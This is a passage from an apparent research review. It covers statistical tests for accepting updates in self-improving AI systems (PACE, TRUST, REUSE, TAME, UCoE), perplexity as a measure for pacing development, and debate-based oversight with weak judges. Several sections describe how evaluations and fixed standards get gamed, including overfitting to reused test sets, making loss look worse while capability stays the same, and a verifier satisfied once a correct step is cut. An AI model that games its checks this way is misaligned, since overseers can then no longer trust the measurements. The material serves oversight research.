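In one set of runs, the starting instructions contained a harmful line, so removing it was known to be a large improvement. With the three-billion-parameter model, the keep-if-better rule accepted an average of three edits per run, and 30% of them brought no improvement on the separate problems. In all five runs, PACE accepted only the removal of the harmful line. Accuracy rose by an average of 74 points with PACE and 54 with keep-if-better, whose results varied widely between runs. With a smaller model, accuracy rose by 57 points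 under both rules.

In other runs, no large improvement was available, and random variation in the models' answers made the scores noisy. The keep-if-better rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of these were false acceptances. The weakest model ended 4.9 points below where it started. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

PACE's caution can make it miss some real improvement. When Shawn made the harmful line milder, so that removing it was worth about 18 points, keep-if-better gained all 18 and PACE gained 14. PACE also limits the chance of a false acceptance for each decision, not for the whole run, so developers should expect up to five false acceptances if a run tests 100 useless candidates.

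### Limiting errors over a whole run

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the entire run. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and give all the tests together a fixed error budget. With a budget of 5%, the test numbered k can use the level

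0.05 / (k(k + 1)).

The allowed chance of a false acceptance is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second, and 0.045% for the tenth. These levels never add up to more than 5%, however long the run lasts. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the chances of each, so the chance of any false acceptance in the whole run is at most 5%. If developers measure the same thing throughout and change the system only when a candidate passes, there is at least a 95% chance that the system's average performance never falls.

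Real improvements often fail at such levels. Wu and colleagues calculated that a candidate with a 55% win rate passes one version of their test 29% of the time at the 5% level, with up to 512 comparisons. At the tenth test's level, it passes less than 5% of the time. A different test would help only a little, because no test limited to 512 comparisons could pass this candidate more than 15% of the time at that level.

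The extra strictness may also help little. In four sets of 2,000 simulated runs, a plain 5% limit per test led to a false acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs, and the whole-run budget reduced this to 0.2% or less. But systems under that budget ended up less useful in all four sets and used more comparisons. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of candidates exactly as good as their predecessors, and accepting those is as harmless here as in Go.

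The test worked as intended on a real image classifier, though over only two steps. Wu and colleagues trained several branches from the current model and tested the most promising one on 25,000 random draws from a set of images. The first candidate was right where its predecessor was wrong on 3,941 draws, and the reverse was true on 954, so they accepted it. The next candidate had scored 0.43 points higher than its predecessor on the images used to choose among branches, but in the test it was right where its predecessor was wrong on 401 draws and the reverse was true on 405, so they rejected it. Each test took about half a minute, while all the training took about four hours.

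### Limiting the share of bad updates

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably worse than the versions they replaced. A single bad update may therefore be tolerable among twenty accepted updates, but not when it is the only one accepted.

Developers using TRUST first choose a tolerance. The null hypothesis becomes that the candidate is worse by at least that much, so a candidate that is about as good as its predecessor can pass. TRUST then collects evidence by betting, as PACE does, and adds a correction that demands more from tasks used in earlier rounds. The level for each test is

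level = (fraction spent) × (budget left) × (updates accepted so far + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. The last factor makes later tests easier after many acceptances, because one more mistake would then be a smaller share of the total. A language model reads the history of the run and suggests spending more of the budget on promising candidates. Its advice can't break the guarantee, because TRUST fixes the level before it sees the candidate's results.

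Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two reading-comprehension benchmarks and one programming benchmark, each with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash. The agents could change how they reasoned, chose tools, used memory and organised their work. Each combination of benchmark and model had five runs of 30 rounds, with 200 tasks used to decide which changes to accept and 300 others used to measure true performance. The table gives averages over the six combinations. For the Statistical Gödel Machine, it shows the better of the two versions that Gao and colleagues built.

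| Acceptance rule | What it limits | Final gain in points | Accepted updates that were not improvements | Real improvements accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | nothing | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | error in each decision | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | any error in the run | 2.8 | 0% | under 1% |
| TRUST | share of bad updates | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

TRUST reduced the share of accepted inferior updates from 45.59% to 2.78%. Its theoretical guarantee is much weaker. Gao and colleagues set the tolerance at 10 points and the budget at 30%, which guarantees only that, on average, at most 30% of accepted updates will lose 10 points or more. PACE made fewer mistakes than TRUST but also found fewer improvements. The Statistical Gödel Machine made no mistakes because it accepted only three updates in 30 runs.

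The keep-if-better rule's average final gain was only 1.2 points below TRUST's, and it finished ahead of TRUST in two of the six combinations, even though nearly half of the updates it accepted were not improvements. It accepted half of all the real improvements, which made up for most of the damage. Its performance was less steady along the way, and in its worst combination it fell by an average of 8.5 points from an earlier peak.

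A tolerance can also let small losses from each update add up, so that a long series of updates ends with performance far below where it started. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on updates to medical prediction models, where this is called "bio-creep". In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) guard against it by comparing every version with a fixed anchor as well as with its predecessor.

Agents often propose several candidates at once, and testing each one separately means rerunning the predecessor every time. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, compare a whole batch with one shared set of the predecessor's results and stop once the outcome is clear. Their method also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict which tasks are hard, and bases its decision only on the part of each new score that those predictions don't explain. In six recorded runs where a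 model rewrote its own instructions, the method decided every round correctly after collecting an average of 19.4% of the possible scores.

### Reusing one test set

In most of these experiments, the agent faced the same test questions every round. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* why an ordinary correction for the number of tests is then not enough. Such a correction accounts for luck in picking the best of several candidates and for luck over many rounds, but it is valid only if the candidates were designed independently of the test questions. An agent that sees its scores keeps the changes that happened to suit those questions and builds the next candidates on them. Eventually a candidate can pass because it fits the test set, even if it is no better on new questions. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the scores give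 the agent information about the test questions.

Under their remedy, REUSE, the agent learns only which candidate passed, if any, and never sees scores or which questions a candidate got wrong. It can freely use other data to develop its ideas. The decisions still reveal a little about the test set, but developers can count the possible sequences of decisions. Suppose a run tests eight candidates per round and has accepted two candidates by the time it reaches round ten. The two acceptances could have fallen in any of 36 pairs of earlier rounds, with 64 choices of candidates, which makes 2,304 possible histories. REUSE divides the error budget among all the comparisons that could arise under any history, including those that never happen. With a total budget of 5%, each comparison in this example gets a significance level of about two in a billion.

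The lead that a candidate needs grows slowly as the significance level falls. By Sun and colleagues' formula, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect here is only about two and a half times as large as for a single test at 5%.

In their experiment, a language model repeatedly modified a program that predicts forest types from map data. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates per round, and there were 30 runs for each size of test set. They measured true performance on 50,000 separate examples. With 2,000 test examples, the results were:

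| Acceptance rule | Average true gain in points | False acceptances in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the best-scoring candidate | 7.04 | 75 of about 390 |
| 5% test for each candidate | 6.45 | 4 of about 190 |
| 5% divided evenly over all possible comparisons | 2.35 | 0 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 0 |

REUSE avoided false acceptances without losing progress, whereas dividing the budget evenly lost two thirds of the gain. REUSE probably did better because it uses much more of its budget on the early rounds. However, its guarantee depends on keeping the scores secret, because developers who see them and adjust the agent accordingly pass information about the test set into it. As in the TRUST experiment, keeping the best scorer led to about the same final performance.

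### A frozen model that seemed to learn

A correct formula doesn't help if the measurements put into it are unreliable. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) checked their measurements by putting a frozen control, an unchanged model, through the same evaluation as their trained models. Any improvement in the control had to be measurement error.

Xu and colleagues first gave the frozen model, Qwen3-8B, the same 200 mathematics problems twice and recorded one answer per problem each time. The model always used its most likely wording, so the answers should have matched. Instead, it appeared to have learned to solve 6 problems and lost the ability to solve 9. This happened mainly because the server processed many requests together, which slightly changes the calculations. When Xu and colleagues compared request settings, 16 of 200 verdicts changed with 64 requests in progress at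 once, and 4 changed with one request at a time.

Drawing many answers per problem makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove every false gain. Researchers sometimes say that training has "expanded" a model's abilities if the model solves a problem it previously failed in every attempt. The frozen model had failed 25 competition problems in all 128 attempts. In another 128 attempts, it solved 7 of them at least once, so 28% of the problems would have counted as expansion. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average can easily fail every attempt in one batch and succeed once in the next.

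All seven had exactly one correct answer, so requiring two correct answers seemed to be enough. Xu and colleagues then made 110 comparisons by pairing eleven evaluations of the untrained model with one another in both orders. Even with the stricter requirement, the model appeared to reach 5.8% of the problems it had not reached before, so the first frozen comparison had shown zero only by luck.

Their corrected test uses no such threshold:

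1. Combine the eleven evaluations, which gives 1,408 answers to each problem from the untrained model.
2. For each problem, use Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely the trained model's success count would be if its true success rate had not risen.
3. Adjust for testing 60 problems at once, so that false findings make up no more than 5% of the findings on average.
4. Hold out each of the eleven evaluations in turn and treat it as if it came from a trained model.

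The held-out evaluations produced no findings. Xu and colleagues used this test to compare self-training with training on a stronger model's answers. Of 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, 8 to 11 improved detectably in each run with the stronger model's answers, compared with at most two with self-training. On the ten problems that the original model had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive.

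They also found losses that an average would hide. On a set of 1,163 problems of middling difficulty, one form of self-training raised mean accuracy by 5.6 points, but the model could no longer reliably solve 106 problems that it had reliably solved before. A frozen model typically appeared to lose only 8. This candidate would have passed a test of average accuracy but failed Christiano's stricter ordering.

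Repeating the training also changed the result. Another form of self-training raised accuracy by 4.0 points in one run and lowered it by 2.8 and 1.0 points in two others, with the same method and amount of data. A test on a finished model therefore certifies that model, not the training method. To certify the method, developers would have to repeat the training many times and compare the runs, which raises the problem of the ignition test again.

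### Do strict tests lead to better systems?

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) doubt that head-to-head tests against the predecessor certify a step. In their experiments, Qwen2.5 models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' requests and solving mathematics problems. A model proposed four new versions in each round. Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and methods before the main runs, did eight runs for each setting, and measured true accuracy on 600 separate questions.

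None of the stricter rules tested beat keep-if-better over whole runs. A conventional paired test at the 5% level ended 7.4 and 12.3 points of accuracy below it in the two settings where models sorted questions by type. Another rule chose the best candidate on half the test set and confirmed it on the other half. With 16 test questions, it ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better on average. A rule tuned on earlier pilot runs ended 2.1 points below. Neither average difference was statistically significant.

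The small test set is part of the explanation. With 16 questions, a candidate must win at least five deciding questions to pass a 5% paired test, and if there are exactly five, it must win them all. Most real improvements are too small for that. Hu and Tang also suggest that reusing the questions makes keep-if-better stricter than it looks. Suppose the predecessor's true accuracy is 70%, but it was lucky and scored 80% on the test questions. Every later candidate has to beat 80% on the same questions, so one that is only as good as the predecessor will usually fail. Their experiments are consistent with this "lock-in" but didn't isolate it as the cause.

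Their results offer much less support for keep-if-better as a source of evidence. With 16 test questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its true accuracy, and with 256 questions it was 1 to 5 points above. In the bank task, scores on the 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6. When a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, started from instructions that were already good, the measured gains on two tasks were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but the true changes were −2.2 and zero.

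Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting version and the current one on 64 questions that played no part in choosing between candidates. This removed the average exaggeration in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. They note that 5.7 points is still as large as a typical gain, and that confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

The dissent therefore concerns how good the system becomes, and it fits the other experiments, where keep-if-better also finished close to the best rules. It doesn't show that developers can skip tests when they need to know whether a particular step improved the system. As in Go, a mistake does little harm if later rounds can undo it. A false acceptance does more harm if people use every version as soon as it passes, or if each version is used in judging the next.

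### What a test certifies when a judge decides

The evidence for all these rules comes from tasks with answer keys or automatic checks, such as mathematics problems, image labels and programs with tests. Essays and advice have neither answer keys nor automatic checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* that a reliable score can require expert knowledge and expensive labelled examples, and they propose accepting changes by pairwise judgement instead. The mathematics is easy to adapt to such judgements. Shawn writes that PACE can use a preference between two outputs in place of a right and a wrong answer, although his experiments used only tasks with answer keys.

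The null hypothesis then becomes that the judge prefers the candidate no more than half the time. Rejecting it shows only that the judge prefers the candidate. In the earlier example of a judge biased toward length, the candidate with a 57% win rate would reach a wealth of 20 after about 300 comparisons on average, given a well-chosen stake. A stricter significance level would only delay this. A frozen control would not expose the bias either, since two copies of the same model write answers of similar length.

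The guarantees also require a judge that stays the same. Wu and colleagues specify that a candidate must not be able to change the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget. When a model judges its own successors, each accepted step may replace the judge. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine for agents that produce some of their own data and tests, and keeps an audit record of every decision and the error budget it used. He leaves open whether the original guarantees hold in that setting, and his experiments don't settle the question. In single runs on 52 software-repair tasks, the full system solved four more tasks than a control when both used one strong model, and five more when both used another. Those runs left out the part that tests changes to the agent's instructions and tools, because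 it took too long.

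## The view that each version should be scored against fixed standards

When a test compares each candidate only with its predecessor, a slightly worse version that gets through becomes the standard for the next one, and the small losses add up, as in bio-creep. Some researchers therefore want developers to measure every version against something that stays the same, such as the starting version's scores, the best scores reached so far or a fixed body of text.

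A test of the average doesn't prevent this. At every update, gains on one kind of task can hide losses on another, as in the earlier example of letters and medicine doses.

### The four settings of TAME

Hamm and Zhang divide tasks into categories and score each category separately. Their model of acceptance rules, TAME, takes its name from four settings:

- Tolerance (η) is how far a candidate may fall below the reference level in any category.
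- The anchor is that reference level. It can be the predecessor's score, the starting version's score or a record, meaning the highest score that any accepted version has reached in the category.
- Margin (τ) is how much the candidate's average must exceed its predecessor's.
- Evaluation data are the questions that decide the matter, which may or may not be visible to whoever proposes the changes.

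A candidate passes if it meets both of these conditions:

average(candidate) − average(predecessor) ≥ τ

score(candidate) ≥ anchor − η, in every category.

PACE and the Statistical Gödel Machine have no category check, which amounts to an infinite tolerance.

TAME has two main guarantees, and both hold with high probability for every version accepted during a run, whoever or whatever proposes the changes. If the margin is larger than the error in the measured gain, every accepted update really does raise the average, so the system can't go round in circles. If the anchor is the starting version, no category ever falls below its starting level by more than

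η + 2ε,

where ε is the largest error in any category's measured score. With records as the anchor, the same limit applies to falls from the best level reached. The error counts twice because it can affect both scores in the comparison. Suppose the tolerance is 0.02 and ε is 0.05. The starting version's true score is 0.80, but it measures 0.75. A candidate with a true score of 0.68 measures 0.73 and just passes, although it is 0.12 worse.

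These guarantees need a lot of data. For six categories with 100 questions each, Hamm and Zhang's formula gives an ε of about 0.18 for one round of testing at 95% confidence. A tolerance of 0.05 then guarantees only that no category falls by more than about 0.40. Reducing ε to 0.05 takes about 1,200 questions per category, and more if the guarantee has to cover a long run.

### How a category can lose half its score

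Suppose a system has two equally important categories, developers can measure both exactly, and the anchor is the predecessor. The tolerance is 0.05 and the margin is 0.01. The system starts with a score of 1 in the first category and 0 in the second. Each candidate loses 0.05 in the first and gains 0.07 in the second, so the average rises by exactly the margin.

| Accepted steps | First category | Second category | Average |
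|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 14 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

Every step passes because each candidate is within the tolerance of the version just before it. After ten steps, the average has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, but the first category has lost half its score. A smaller margin allows the same loss for a smaller gain in the average. With a margin of 0.001, nineteen such steps would leave the first category at 0.05 and the average at only 0.519.

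With the starting version as the anchor, the first step passes and the second fails, since 0.90 is below 1 − 0.05. Rejecting the second step protects the first category but leaves the average at 0.51. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the categories. Hamm and Zhang recommend category checks for safety requirements and for tasks so different that a gain on one can't make up for a large loss on another.

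The start and record anchors give different results once a category has improved. In another of Hamm and Zhang's examples, a category rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and then loses 0.019 with each further update, while the average keeps rising. With a tolerance of 0.02, the category falls only to 0.781 under the record anchor, but to 0.496 under the start anchor and to 0.325 over 25 updates under the predecessor anchor. The average is lowest under the record anchor, at 0.458, compared with 0.578 under the start anchor and 0.650 under the predecessor anchor.

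### Testing the anchors

Hamm and Zhang tested five rules for accepting edits to a system prompt. A small model, Qwen3-4B, both proposed the edits and did the tasks under the prompt. The tasks fell into six categories (four kinds of arithmetic, counting legs and simple geometry), and a program marked the answers. Hamm and Zhang chose tasks that conflicted, so an edit that helped one often hurt another. They ran each rule 15 times, with 50 proposed edits per run. A run lost a category if, at any point, an accepted prompt scored more than 0.2 below the starting prompt in that category.

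| Acceptance rule | Gain in average score | Accepted updates per run | Runs that lost a category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-if-better | 0.44 | 9.7 | 7 of 15 |
| Margin, no anchor | 0.40 | 5.1 | 6 of 15 |
| Margin, predecessor anchor | 0.34 | 4.1 | 0 of 15 |
| Margin, start anchor | 0.37 | 5.2 | 0 of 15 |
| Margin, record anchor | 0.34 | 3.6 | 0 of 15 |

Without an anchor, 13 of 30 runs lost a category, compared with none of 30 with a start or record anchor. In one run, the first accepted edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while the geometry score fell from 0.29 to 0.08. None of these losses remained at the end of a run, so checking only the final prompt would have missed all 13. They matter when people use every version as soon as it passes.

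This experiment supports checking categories but doesn't favor fixed anchors, because the predecessor anchor also prevented every loss. Each run accepted only about four updates, so small losses had little chance to add up. The evidence for fixed anchors comes from simulations with 300 proposals per run. When the categories conflicted strongly, the predecessor anchor lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, depending on the simulated problem, compared with under 1% for the start and record anchors.

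The margin helped in a separate test that began with an already good prompt. Without a margin, the average fell by more than 0.02 at some point in 7 of 10 runs, and 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain. A margin of one standard error prevented all such falls and barely reduced final performance.

A fixed anchor reduces the number of accepted updates. Given the same measurements, the record anchor accepts only candidates that the start anchor would also accept, and the start anchor accepts only candidates that would pass without any anchor. In the prompt experiment, most of the drop in acceptances came from the margin, and the start anchor ended 0.06 below keep-if-better. In the simulations with strong conflict, it ended 0.13 to 0.20 below. A run can also get stuck when every useful change reverses some earlier gain. Chris Leong points out that a worse version may be a better basis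 for the next round, and an anchor can rule such a version out.

Full certainty requires a much stricter test. In simulations that met the conditions of the guarantees, none of 608,743 accepted updates lowered the true average. But with 100 questions per category, an update needed a margin of 0.19 to pass, and only one did in 18,000 runs.

### Pairs of answers with a known winner

All these scores came from programs that can check whether an answer is right. Hamm and Zhang note that if the scoring is off by up to β, the limit on losses loosens by 2β, and that the guarantee no longer holds if the judge is a language model whose bias is unknown. For essays and advice, developers could keep the starting version's answers and have a judge compare every later version with them. Every version would then face the same opponent, but a judge biased toward length would still give longer answers higher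 scores.

Another option is to give the judge itself a fixed test. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with a method called UCoE in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*. The judge is a verifier, a program that has a language model score an answer on several criteria and combines the scores into one number. The working model drafts an answer, the verifier identifies its weakest point, and the model revises the draft once. The verifier then selects which of the two answers the user gets. After an accepted revision, the system may save a short piece of general advice for later tasks.

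To test verifiers, UCoE builds response contrasts, pairs of answers that differ in one deliberately damaged property. It starts with an answer by the working model and makes a worse copy in one of these ways:

- It deletes the two sentences that carry the most information.
- It inserts a claim that an outside review, which the task never supplied, reached the opposite conclusion.
- It puts an unrelated passage and checklist in front of the answer.

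For stories, the damage includes inserting a contradiction or cutting off the ending. The undamaged copy should do better on the damaged property, so nobody needs to know the ideal answer. UCoE adds kinds of damage for each benchmark by looking for recurring differences between the working model's answers and a larger model's.

UCoE groups faults into families by kind of damage and chooses the verifier with the highest accuracy on its worst family. Suppose one verifier picks the undamaged answer 95% of the time in two families and 55% in the third, while another does so 75% of the time in all three. The first has the higher average, but UCoE chooses the second because it is right 75% of the time whatever the mix of these faults, while the first could be close to guessing if most faults were of the third kind.

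A better verifier helps only when there is something to choose between. Let q be the share of pairs in which exactly one answer is adequate, and let J be twice the verifier's accuracy on those pairs, minus one, so that guessing gives zero. Replacing one verifier with another changes the share of adequate answers by

(q / 2) × (J of the new verifier − J of the old one).

If 30% of pairs contain one adequate and one inadequate answer, and accuracy on them rises from 60% to 80%, J rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and the gain is 0.15 × 0.4, or 6 percentage points. If the model's draft and revision are always both adequate or both inadequate, q is zero and no verifier can help. The formula applies to the pairs the model produces, so high accuracy on damaged copies is useful only if they resemble the model's real mistakes.

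### What UCoE achieved and who judged it

Xu and colleagues compared UCoE's answers with those the same model gave without feedback or revision. Over six benchmarks of general assistance, writing, conversation and revision, the judge preferred UCoE's answers 59.00% of the time with Qwen3-8B and 57.19% with the larger Qwen3.8-27B, counting ties as half. With the smaller model, four other ways of giving feedback averaged between 45% and 49%, so on average a single revision using their feedback made the answers slightly worse in the judge's view.

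The judge was another language model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which saw each pair of answers in both orders without knowing which method had produced which. No people judged the answers. For the larger working model, the judge was also the model whose answers had helped UCoE find its extra criteria, so some of that preference may reflect a bias toward answers like its own. Such a bias can't explain the result for Qwen3-8B, where a different model supplied the answers that helped UCoE find those criteria.

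Other checks also suggest that the verifier recognises some real improvements. On a writing benchmark, a critic model not used in UCoE preferred the revision to the original draft 71% of the time when the verifier had accepted the revision, and 51% of the time when the verifier had rejected it. On three benchmarks where programs mark the answers, the average score rose from 36.06% to 38.48%. However, with the smaller model, the verifier also accepted 33 revisions that the critic scored lower than the draft.

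### Perplexity, a standard without a judge

Developers can also test a language model on existing text, where a confident tone or extra length can't improve its score. The model reads a passage piece by piece and, before each piece, assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that developers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each actual next piece, then average the results. The average is called the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. If a model gave the next three pieces probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.77.

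In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a common measure of progress across AI companies, to help pace development. Companies would agree on limits based partly on this measure and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These mean that the models typically gave probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% to the piece of text that actually came next.

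In December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve problems, write code and act as assistants. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. Judged by loss alone, GPT-4.5 should be stronger than o3, but it scores 137 and o3 scores 149.

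OpenAI's published perplexity figures are seriously limited as a check on bootstrapping steps because they describe the raw model after pretraining, so a step that changes only later training doesn't affect them. They don't capture amplification either, since OpenAI says that letting a model reason in writing before it answers doesn't lower its perplexity. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 is little better on OpenAI's graph than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier.

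Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress perplexity misses. Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, and used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose 52% as fast as it did for the best of these models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). He isn't sure that the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

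Even as a measure of prediction, perplexity needs a fixed test, because scores change with the text and with how a model divides it into pieces. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the heights of OpenAI's and Anthropic's curves can't be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. A single developer can avoid this problem by testing all its versions on the same text in the same way. The choice of text still matters. OpenAI used computer code, and a model that predicts code better doesn't necessarily give better medical advice.

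### When a fixed standard stops working

A fixed test can become too easy. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. That leaves only about three points for measuring any improvement on GPT-4.1, and companies have largely stopped reporting the test.

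Developers can replace tests that are no longer useful without starting a new scale. The page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes doing this with item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on one scale, much as the Bradley-Terry model does with players. Results from models tested on both an old and a new benchmark link the two. The standard then becomes a series of overlapping tests instead of one fixed test, and an error in linking two of them affects every comparison that relies on that link.

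A verifier can also become outdated, so UCoE reconsiders its verifier as it runs. A new verifier must do better on its weakest family, win more of a separate set of contrasts than it loses to the current verifier, and lose no more than five percentage points of accuracy in any family. Because the last condition compares it with the current verifier, repeated losses in a strong family could add up, as they do in TAME's example, but only while the weakest family kept improving.

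The evidence that updating helps is modest. On one benchmark, UCoE scored 58.30% with updates and 56.60% when it kept its first verifier throughout. A more direct test compared two runs that were identical for the first 256 tasks, after which only one adopted a new verifier. On the next 244 tasks, all in mathematics, the run with the new verifier won 37 comparisons, lost 17 and tied 190. Two equally good runs would split the 54 untied comparisons at least this unevenly about 1% of the time.

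Developers or models can also game a fixed standard. Kaplan warns that a company could stay under a limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, giving up almost nothing. In an acceptance test, developers would instead be tempted to make the model look better by training it on text that resembles the test. Keeping the test questions secret helps, as it did with REUSE, but UCoE's verifier has to reveal some of its criteria because it tells the model what to fix. In one case the verifier objected to a correct step in a derivation, then accepted the answer after the model cut it down to the bare result.

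Finally, a standard detects losses only in what it measures. Hamm and Zhang give the example of a system with several safeguards against the same failure. An update that removes one of them changes no score, because the others still work, so no setting of TAME would reject it. Response contrasts test a verifier only on faults that someone thought to create. Anyone can delete the main points of a transit plan and check that a verifier detects the change, but creating a plan with a flaw that appears only after ten years of growth requires someone who already understands that flaw.

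## The view that judges need help to compare systems stronger than themselves

Finding a flaw in a long plan usually takes more expertise than checking one that someone else has pointed out. A resident who couldn't design a transit network can still check whether a transit plan's passenger figure matches the survey it cites. Some researchers therefore propose that a second strong system look for mistakes in the first one's answer, and that the judge rule only on the resulting disputes rather than assess the whole answer.

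The best-known way to help judges is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute, so that honest argument is the best way to win. Developers can train a system on the verdicts or use them to measure it. To check a bootstrapping step, they could hold debates over the predecessor's and the candidate's answers to the same questions and count how many of each system's answers the judge accepts.

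### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested how much a critic improves a weaker judge's verdicts. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and argued for its own view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, was the same procedure without the critic. The judge always saw the problem and the full solution, so the critic couldn't help simply by revealing hidden information.

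The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids. A program can check the answers to both. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and incorrect ones. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 41%.

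| Debater and judge | Tasks | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Correct verdicts where the judge did its own checking, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | 14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | 14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% |
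| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | 1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 | 53% |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings, though the first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

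Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was no better than the judge. The judge also checked less when it had a critic, and the share of correct verdicts that involved its own checking fell from 82% to 31%. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. Developers can test for both in advance, using tasks with known answers.

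Later speeches rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening positions agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. Developers could therefore use a shorter procedure with one answer, one critique and one ruling.

Very weak judges may need a less combative format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to defeat each other. With the weakest judges, this format did 6.3% better than debate on average, but with two stronger groups of judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

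### What a debate win rate measures

Having the candidate debate its predecessor and counting the wins, as in Go, could mislead developers, and an earlier experiment shows why. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model to win debates about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. The models debated each question twice and swapped sides, so neither would gain an advantage by always defending the right answer.

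After training, the model beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, a lead of about 270 Elo points. The judge's accuracy rose by only 4 percentage points when it watched two copies of the trained model argue instead of two copies of the starting one. The win rate measured how well the model argued for whichever side it was given, not how often it would have chosen the right answer itself.

The 4-point gain was still the first clear evidence that training models to debate could make a judge more accurate. Training a single model to argue without an opponent made it more convincing but didn't improve the judge's accuracy. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single speaker. When the judge read arguments for both sides from speakers who never saw each other's case, it was right 75% of the time. Most of debate's advantage over a single speaker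 therefore came from reading both sides, and little came from rebuttal.

### Ruling on one claimed error at a time

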